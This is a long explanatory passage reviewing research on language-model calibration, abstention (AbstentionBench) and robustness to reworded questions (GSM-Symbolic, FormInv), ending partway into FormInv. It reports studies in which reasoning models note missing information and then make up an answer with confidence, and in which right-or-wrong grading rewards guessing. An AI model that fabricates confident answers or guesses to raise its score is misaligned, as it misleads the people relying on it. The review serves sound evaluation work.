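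GPT-5 scored better at standard and high reasoning effort than at low effort. The evidence for an effect is modest, because the low-effort score had a standard deviation of 0.016 across its three runs, nearly as large as the gap. Standard and high effort were too close to rank. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions about events after their training, and only one had a positive Brier skill score. GPT-5.2 at its "XHigh" setting had a calibration error of 39.5 points, against 12 for Claude Opus 4.5, with comparable accuracy. These are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning effort, but it shows that a high setting doesn't guarantee good calibration.

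The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The volunteer's score of 0.105 was 0.002 behind the leaders, a smaller gap than the variation in the leaders' own scores between runs. The volunteer also improved on constant confidence by about half, the largest improvement in the table. Another person might have done much better or worse, so the result can't establish how people in general compare with models.

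In an early version of the test, on the *Confidence Bench* website in 2025, a human tester scored far higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. That version used 100 questions and a different scoring rule, so the change in the human's lead is hard to interpret. The models in the 2026 results are also no longer the newest, and their scores may be a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### How the question about confidence affects the answer

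The confidence a model states depends partly on how the tester asks for it. ConfidenceBench's prompt gives 25% as the confidence for a pure guess, and nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures fell either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% but were right far more often than that. Perhaps some of the options were easier to rule out than intended, and the models followed the prompt's example instead of estimating how good their guesses were. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may partly reflect how the prompt was framed.

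Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested this problem directly in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways. One prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, and another for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If the prompts measured the same thing, an answer with high confidence in one format should have had high confidence in the others. The correlations between the formats were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

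The models' confidence ratings also conflicted with their decisions to answer or pass. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule for passing, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model with 90% confidence should never pass. Yet the models passed in 27% of these high-confidence cases. They were all small, with at most seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger models may be more coherent.

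Some newer models' confidence barely changes from question to question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on recognising a teenager's writing. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence with a standard deviation of only five points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong, and even for Claude Fable 5 the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12. This is one narrow and unusual task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was one of the two leaders on ConfidenceBench, so a good result there may not carry over to other subjects.

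### Agreement and token probabilities

Researchers can also estimate confidence without using the number a model states. They can ask the same question several times and measure agreement, the share of runs that give the most common answer. They can also use the model's token probabilities. In a common version, P(True), they ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability of the token "True".

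Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten answers to each of the same 842 questions, which covered facts and mathematics. They also tested a probe, a small classifier they had trained to predict, from the model's internal state before it answers, whether repeated answers would agree.

| Source of confidence | Expected calibration error (points) | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
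|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 3.3 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 3.4 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 6.8 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. After the researchers recalibrated it, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, much like the constant confidence in the loophole. Agreement had twice the calibration error but also twice the resolution, enough to give it a better Brier score. It also took about ten times as much computation, because each question needed ten answers.

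Agreement isn't always the best measure of confidence. On 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model, while agreement was below 0.8 for both. P(True) was slightly better than stated confidence for Sonnet and slightly worse for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model got only about nine questions wrong, so one or two different outcomes could have changed its figures noticeably. Still, the best method seems to depend on the model and the questions.

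How often a model repeats an answer can also greatly overstate how likely that answer is to be right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who collected 50 answers to each assigned question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of the questions. That answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

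Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order for only 56% of questions. GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering. In a smaller check on 48 questions with the newer Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

Companies often don't provide token probabilities. They may also be less reliable for reasoning models, according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). A likely cause is that the final answer usually repeats a conclusion the model has just written, so its tokens are highly probable whether or not the conclusion is right. The paper also cites earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for models trained on human feedback.

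The written reasoning may help to identify doubtful answers. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a separate predictor that estimates whether a model's answers are right. The predictor was well calibrated on average for one group of computer-security answers, with a mean confidence of 76% when 75% were correct. But where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50% were correct, compared with 91% of the rest. Correcting the predictor for such features of the reasoning, as well as for the topic, lowered its squared error by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions.

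### Training a model to state its confidence

Since the Brier score favours honest confidence, developers can use it as a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. If the model honestly states confidence q for an answer with probability q of being right, it earns q − q(1 − q), or q², on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

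The logarithmic score would not work here, even though it is a proper scoring rule. Its penalty has no upper limit, so an unsure model could score higher by giving an obviously wrong answer at 0% confidence, which carries no penalty, than by giving its best answer.

Training with the Brier score can reduce calibration error without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced this to the confidence values models state before training, which they call the confidence prior. They sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had confidence below 50%, and the same few high values were common among both right and wrong answers.

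Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model produces. If the model almost never outputs 20%, it has little chance to learn when 20% would be right. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a figure is proportional to how often the model uses it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly moved between a few figures it used often to match its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

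To fix this, they widen the model's range of confidence before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, those get a target of 80% and the wrong ones get 30%. They then train the model on equal numbers of responses at each target, using the wrong responses to teach confidence but not reasoning. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

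Better scores after training don't show what the model has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the researchers had left out of training. Some of the gain may come from how confidence was measured, because the trained models gave it through a probe instead of in words.

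The researchers then checked whether this trained confidence followed accuracy or only the concentration of the model's answers. Concentration is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly, whichever option is correct. On arithmetic questions close to the training examples, one model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. On medical questions about new topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration. Across all the tests, confidence followed concentration more closely as the questions became less like those in training.

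Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two skills, of which only the second transfers: knowing how well they do on familiar kinds of question, and detecting whether their answers are concentrated on one option. The second skill is useful because a competent model is usually right when it strongly favours one answer, but it fails when the model strongly favours a wrong one. On the medical questions, the trained model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although it was almost certain to choose the wrong option on many of them. The experiment used small models that answered without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether large reasoning models learn something better.

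### Errors a model makes confidently and repeatedly

If a model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer on every run, state high confidence and assign the answer a high token probability, so all the usual signals wrongly suggest that the answer is correct. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports from earlier work that agreement can have an AUROC below 0.5 on such errors. This is because the repeated wrong answers rank above right answers that vary a little between runs.

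*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between runs become much rarer, while the number of errors that repeat across runs stays the same or rises. All four types of detection method it tested had serious difficulty with the repeated errors. These could therefore make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

Missing information can have a similar effect. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions that used terms with a special local meaning, without supplying the definitions. Disagreement between ten answers, the spread of votes across the options and stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.62, only a little better than chance. The model could confidently apply a term's ordinary meaning, and none of these measures reliably showed that it needed the definition.

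Confident errors also persist in more recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions whose evidence was hard to find. After a provisional regrading, about half of the wrong answers still had stated confidence above 80%. The share depended on the grading, but every version left a substantial number of these confident errors.

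Asking a different model can catch some of these errors. The method in *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection considerably by adding evidence from a second model's internal state, because different models often repeat different errors. But models also share some errors. Ding found 14 science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as expected by chance. A few of those questions may have faulty reference answers. On the rest, a user who trusted an answer because two companies' models agreed on it would have been misled.

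## AbstentionBench: does a model decline questions it cannot answer?

Some questions should not get a definite answer. If a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, the only safe reply is to ask for the weight. Researchers call any reply that declines to give a definite answer an abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured abstention in 20 models and found that two models with extra training in reasoning abstained much less often than the models they were built from.

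### The questions and the grading

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions. Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta took most of the datasets from earlier research and sorted the unanswerable questions into six kinds.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | An unsolved scientific problem |
| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
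| Stale | A fact that changed after the model's training |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma on which people disagree |
| Underspecified context | A medical question without the patient's details |
| Underspecified intent | A question about "the president" that names no country |

For mathematics and science, AbstentionBench includes new questions made from three popular benchmarks. It uses problems that give some facts before the final question, keeping each original and adding a copy with those facts deleted. A model should solve the original and decline to answer the copy.

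A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. Asking for the missing fact, correcting a false premise or answering each possible reading of an ambiguous question all count. Two measures summarise the results:

abstention recall = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all unanswerable questions

abstention precision = unanswerable questions declined ÷ all questions declined

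A model that declines everything has perfect recall but poor precision. Most models had precision close to 100% on most datasets, so Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall.

The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses. It missed 17% of the real abstentions, and 14% of the responses it marked as abstentions were not. Errors of this size could easily change the ranking of models that are two or three points apart. The judge's prompt also includes the label for whether the model should have abstained, which could bias how it labels a vague response.

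### The effect of reasoning training

The table shows results averaged across the datasets. The first two pairs each compare a model with a version of it that had further training in reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Abstention recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 with reasoning training) | 80 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 81 | 46 |
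| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1 | 80 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 68 |

Recall fell by 28 points in one pair and 20 in the other, which averages to the 24-point drop the paper reports. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models get most of their training. Model size made almost no difference, as the two Llama 3.1 models show.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training discourages reasoning models from declining. Developers typically train these models on problems that all have a right answer and reward them for giving it, so declining never earns a reward. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, but then made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems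 and fell on another.

The evidence that reasoning training in general has this effect was weak. It came mainly from two open models, and the test cut off their reasoning after about 4,000 tokens. For s1.1, the researchers then added the words "Final Answer:", which may itself have led the model to answer. OpenAI's o1 was only three points below GPT-4o, and raising its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. In the Tülu 3 models, the final stage of reinforcement learning lowered recall by only one or two points.

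### Has the finding held?

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six families of open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six families. The reasoning versions identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning afterward.

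All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a small study. The people had an easier task, since they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

The models' main problem seems to be that they answer even when they notice that information is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper, reached this conclusion by analyzing reasoning models' outputs. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found the same tendency in Qwen3 models. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions solved over 90% of answerable problems but declined only 47% to 48% of unanswerable ones. Even when the smaller model explicitly noted a missing fact in its reasoning, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

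Adding two sentences to the prompt that told the models to abstain if a question was unanswerable raised these rates to 75% and 79%. Li and Gu then trained each model on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. This raised abstention to 86% without any special prompt. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by about three points, and the models declined about 3% of them. Since training on one example improved abstention so much, the failure to abstain is probably not a deep limit on reasoning.

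Leading commercial models still answer many questions they should decline. In *TIAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 declined 68% of mathematics problems with missing facts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 62%. They declined 59% and 56% of questions with false premises, though these percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 27 questions. But they declined 96% and 100% of questions whose answer nobody knows.

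*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight newer models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right option present and then with it replaced by another wrong one. A model that knew the subject should have abstained far more often after the change, but abstention rates rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically clear for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. How often a model abstained depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. With the right answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49% and ChatGPT Astra on 63%.

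The broader finding that models answer many questions they should decline has held. Reasoning training made this problem worse in most, but not all, of the open models that researchers could compare directly. Its effect on the leading commercial models is untested because a clean test needs a version from before the reasoning training, which outside researchers don't have.

### Answer rate and error rate

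Abstention also makes sense when a question has an answer but the model probably doesn't know it. Declining more of these questions reduces errors but also loses some right answers. Researchers show this trade-off with a risk-coverage curve. "Coverage" here means the answer rate, and "risk" means the share of given answers that are wrong.

To draw the curve, a tester sorts the answers by confidence and sets the threshold so that the model gives only its most confident answer. The tester then lowers the threshold to include one more answer at a time, adding a point to the curve at each step. The table shows these steps for ten hypothetical answers.

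| Confidence threshold (%) | Answer added at this step | Answer rate (%) | Wrong answers so far | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | Right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 96 | Right | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 93 | Wrong | 30 | 1 | 33 |
| 90 | Right | 40 | 1 | 25 |
| 86 | Right | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| 82 | Right | 60 | 1 | 17 |
| 77 | Right | 70 | 1 | 14 |
| 64 | Wrong | 80 | 2 | 25 |
| 55 | Right | 90 | 2 | 22 |
| 40 | Wrong | 100 | 3 | 30 |

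Someone who can accept errors in 15% of answers could set the threshold at 77% and get answers to seven questions in ten. The early jump to 33% comes from one confident mistake among three answers. With thousands of questions, the curve would be much smoother.

The last column averages 18.7%, which approximates the area under the curve (lower is better). Putting all the right answers first would reduce this average to 6.5%, while a random order would give about 30%. Only the order of the answers affects the curve, so it measures discrimination, as AUROC does, and not calibration.

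Published error rates can be hard to compare because testers divide by different totals. At the 77% threshold, the model answers six questions correctly, answers one incorrectly and abstains on three. The wrong answer is 14% of the answers given, 10% of all questions, and 25% of the questions the model did not get right.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to abstain when they were unlikely to succeed, and measured error rates as a share of all questions, including those the models declined. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by 3.1 points. The model must have declined at least 73% of the problems, nearly all of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

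### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

An accuracy score would show only that Arora and colleagues' cautious model had lost 3.1 points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining even when the chance is only 1%. A model that abstains when uncertain will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

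Kalai and colleagues checked ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers tune their models to do well on the main benchmarks, so Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not change the incentive to guess.

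They propose changing the existing benchmarks instead. Each question's instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

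A model that answers all ten questions in the table gets seven right and three wrong, so it scores 7 − 9 = −2. If it declines the three questions on which its confidence is below 75%, it gets six right and one wrong and scores 6 − 3 = 3. Under ordinary grading, answering everything would score higher, with seven points instead of six.

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the threshold t gives every developer the same target. It also lets testers vary t and check whether the model answers less often, and more accurately, as the penalty rises.

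### Objections to the remedy

Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who uses it and for what. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that a clearly stated threshold still allows objective grading. They also acknowledge that the three categories don't account for how serious an error is, and leave out useful replies such as a hedged answer or a question to the user.

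A more basic difficulty is that the model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right, because a penalty cannot stop an error that the model is sure about. Models may also apply the rule badly. In the previous section, small Qwen models sometimes declined to give answers they had rated at 90% or more, even though their penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. Their scores would partly reflect how well they followed the rule.

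The score can also favour a useless model. With t = 0.75, a model that declines every question scores zero, while one that answers every question and is right 70% of the time scores −0.2 per question. That ranking is fair if errors are harmful enough to justify the penalty, but a buyer would also need to see the answer rate.

Using the same rule as a training reward creates another problem. Multiplying the three scores by 1 − t and adding t turns them into 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, without changing which choice is best. Arora and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning with this kind of reward can produce a model that always abstains. Early in training the model rarely succeeds, so abstaining earns more reward, and once it stops trying it has almost no successes to learn from. In a maze task, this happened with every abstention reward of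 0.3 or more that they tested. Their own method avoids this by maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of two probabilities, that of success and that of avoiding an error. The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so training keeps pushing the model to try.

### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis uses such a penalty in its test of factual knowledge, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This corresponds to t = 0.5, with a penalty of 1.

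When the test came out, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, both 39%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 64% for Grok 4. Despite their equal accuracy, their net scores were therefore about −10 and 0. Only three leading models scored above zero.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. On the December 2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it did not get right, compared with only 4% for two Gemini 4 models. With a penalty of 1, a knowledgeable model can come first while still guessing often, and a higher t would penalize those guesses more.

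### Conformal prediction

A system that is unsure of one answer can also give several. Conformal prediction determines how many answers it must give to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies this method to language models without needing their token probabilities.

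The tester asks the model each question several times and ranks the different answers by how often they occur. The tester starts with calibration questions, whose answers are known, and notes the rank of the right answer each time. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions, and the right answer ranks first on 80, second on 12, and lower or nowhere on the other seven. For a 90% probability of including the right answer, the tester sorts the 99 ranks and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. That rank is 2, so the system gives the two most frequent answers to every new question.

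This works if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question's rank is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among all the ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a worse model produces larger sets. But if users start to ask harder questions than those in the calibration set, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

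Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over questions, so coverage can be lower on hard ones. If half the questions are easy and their sets always contain the right answer, the sets for the hard half need to contain it only 80% of the time for the average to reach 90%.

Mouzouni's version has a further weakness. When the threshold is above 1, as in the example, and all the runs give the same answer, there is no second answer to add, so the system warns that the right one may be missing. This warning counts as a success under the guarantee, yet it appears on every unanimous question, including the many that the model got right.

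The method is more useful for judging how far to trust the most frequent answer alone. Mouzouni estimates that this answer was acceptable 94.6% of the time for GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics, and 66.5% of the time for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano on a broad knowledge test. Both figures are valid only if every question has an acceptable answer. The questions in AbstentionBench would not meet that condition unless the tester accepted "this cannot be answered" as correct.

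Researchers have also used conformal prediction to filter the steps of a model's reasoning so that, with a chosen probability, the remaining steps include no false ones. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this while the model is writing, and stop it once an uncertainty score crosses a threshold. An earlier method, which removed doubtful steps afterwards, kept an average of only 17% of the steps on one set of questions. For many questions it kept none, which still satisfies the guarantee because an empty response contains no false steps.

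## GSM-Symbolic and FormInv: the same problem reworded

The tests described so far ask each question in only one wording. A model might answer correctly because its method works on any similar problem, or because its training text contained that question and its solution. Testers can look for the difference by comparing the model's accuracy across variants, which are new versions of a question with the same logic and difficulty. GSM-Symbolic, released in October 2024, did this for school arithmetic, and FormInv, from May 2026, did it for mathematical theorems.

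### From one problem to many

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic* from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of GSM8K's test questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, listing the values each variable could take, and adding conditions such as divisibility so that the answer stayed a whole number. Software then filled in random values and calculated the answers. They made 50 versions of each template, for a total of 5,000 questions, or 50 parallel tests of 100.

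The table adapts one of their problems. If x is Friday's number and y is Saturday's, the answer is always x + y + 2x.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting problem | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| New names | Maria picks 44 plums on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and so on | 190 |
| New numbers | Oliver picks 37 kiwis on Friday and 65 on Saturday, and so on | 176 |
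| Irrelevant clause | The starting problem, plus the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | 190 |

Small kiwis still count, so the remark changes nothing. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns are averages over the 50 parallel tests.

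| Model | Original 100 questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Irrelevant clause added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat version) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

When the researchers changed only the names, accuracy stayed close to the original score. Changing the numbers lowered it more. Most models scored higher on the original questions than on the average variant, and the researchers suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the models' training text, a problem known as contamination.

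The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, by 19 points even for o1-preview. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, none of which used any irrelevant fact, mostly failed to restore accuracy, though a few weaker models improved a lot.

GSM-Symbolic concluded that models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". It also cited a steep fall in accuracy when problems gained clauses that affect the answer, such as a third price band and a discount on a phone call. But those clauses make a problem harder, so adding them doesn't test robustness, and o1-preview still scored 94% with both added.

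### Chance, larger numbers and ambiguous clauses

The paper also treated the spread of scores across the 50 parallel tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores differed by about 15 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied, in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, that chance alone would produce such a spread. If a model has probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is:

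√[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

For p = 0.82 and n = 100, this is 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically differ by about 17 points. The calculation treats all the questions as independent, but the 50 tests share their templates, so the expected spread is somewhat smaller.

The score on the original questions is just as noisy, because it comes from a single set of 100. Once the three critics allowed for this, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results look doubtful because the published scores may contain a copying error. The base and chat versions of Gemma 7B have the same average and standard deviation on the variants, and so do the two versions of Llama 3 8B, although the versions of each model differ by at least 13 points on the original questions. Taking all the models together, the critics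 found weak evidence of a real decline.

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each original score as exact, which made most of the drops significant. They have since acknowledged that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Those assumptions seem better, since a different choice of 100 originals would have given a different score.

Some variants were also harder than the originals. In one template about a child's toys, the total ranged from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original. The post in ICLR Blogposts used a separate addition test to estimate that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone. The model's total drop on GSM-Symbolic was 5.9 points.

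Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found the same shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset. They reran 20 of the original models and compared each question with its own variants, so that differences in difficulty between templates would not obscure the result. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models, but for four of these the change was no longer significant once they adjusted for the size of the numbers.

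Neither objection explains the effect of the irrelevant clause, which was large and significant for all 25 models. But some clauses may not have been irrelevant, since a reader might reasonably wonder why a question mentions five small kiwis if they make no difference.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause could affect the answer and kept only the 117 it classified as irrelevant, including one about four of the boys being siblings of some of the girls. It rejected a remark that a player's three baskets had later counted for two points instead of three, which clearly could change the total.

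The drop on the unfiltered questions was about as large as in 2024. On the filtered questions, it was between zero and two points for all three models, too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o was in both studies, so newer models can't fully explain the smaller drop.

The filter could remove real failures along with the faulty questions. If GPT-5.5 misreads an irrelevant clause as relevant, it removes that question, and other models may well have made the same mistake. Claude Opus, as a second auditor, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. People would make better auditors, but this result shows that the 2024 drops are poor evidence about current models.

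### How FormInv rewords a theorem

School arithmetic is now too easy to separate strong models. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) instead uses 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics verified by the proof-checking program Lean. Models had to answer TRUE or FALSE to each statement. GPT-4o rewrote each theorem in up to eight ways. The failure rates below are averages for four chat models on the first 50 theorems.

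| Kind of rewording | Example | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and sentence structure | A different word with the same meaning | 5.3 |
| Quantifiers | "Every number" becomes "any number" | 4.0 |
| Active to passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2 |
| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" | 4.0 |
| Logical connectives | "If and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2 |
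| Order of a comparison | "√x ≥ 0" becomes "0 ≤ √x" | 8.3 |
| Unpacked definition | "Prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7 |
| Equivalent in other mathematical terms | The same fact in another branch's vocabulary | 7.3 |

Lean had verified the original theorems but not the 657 rewordings. Thomas and Thomas checked these with fixed patterns and algebra software where they could, read a fifth of the simpler rewordings by hand, and had an expert read every rewording of the last two kinds. They also suspected a rewording was faulty if at least six of nine models accepted the original but rejected the rewording.

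This check found errors in the connective rewordings. One theorem states that a number which divides both m and n also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part. That is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The benchmark had therefore marked models wrong for correctly answering FALSE. Seven of the 15 connective rewordings that the researchers audited had errors of this kind, and removing them cut the failure rate from 22% to about 11%.

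### The invariance gap and the nine models

FormInv measures how much a model's answers to one theorem vary with the wording:

invariance gap = √[p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of the theorem's versions that the model answers correctly. A model that gets six of eight versions right has a gap of 0.43. The gap is largest, 0.5, when exactly half the answers are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. The table gives each model's average gap over the first 50 theorems, along with two other measures.

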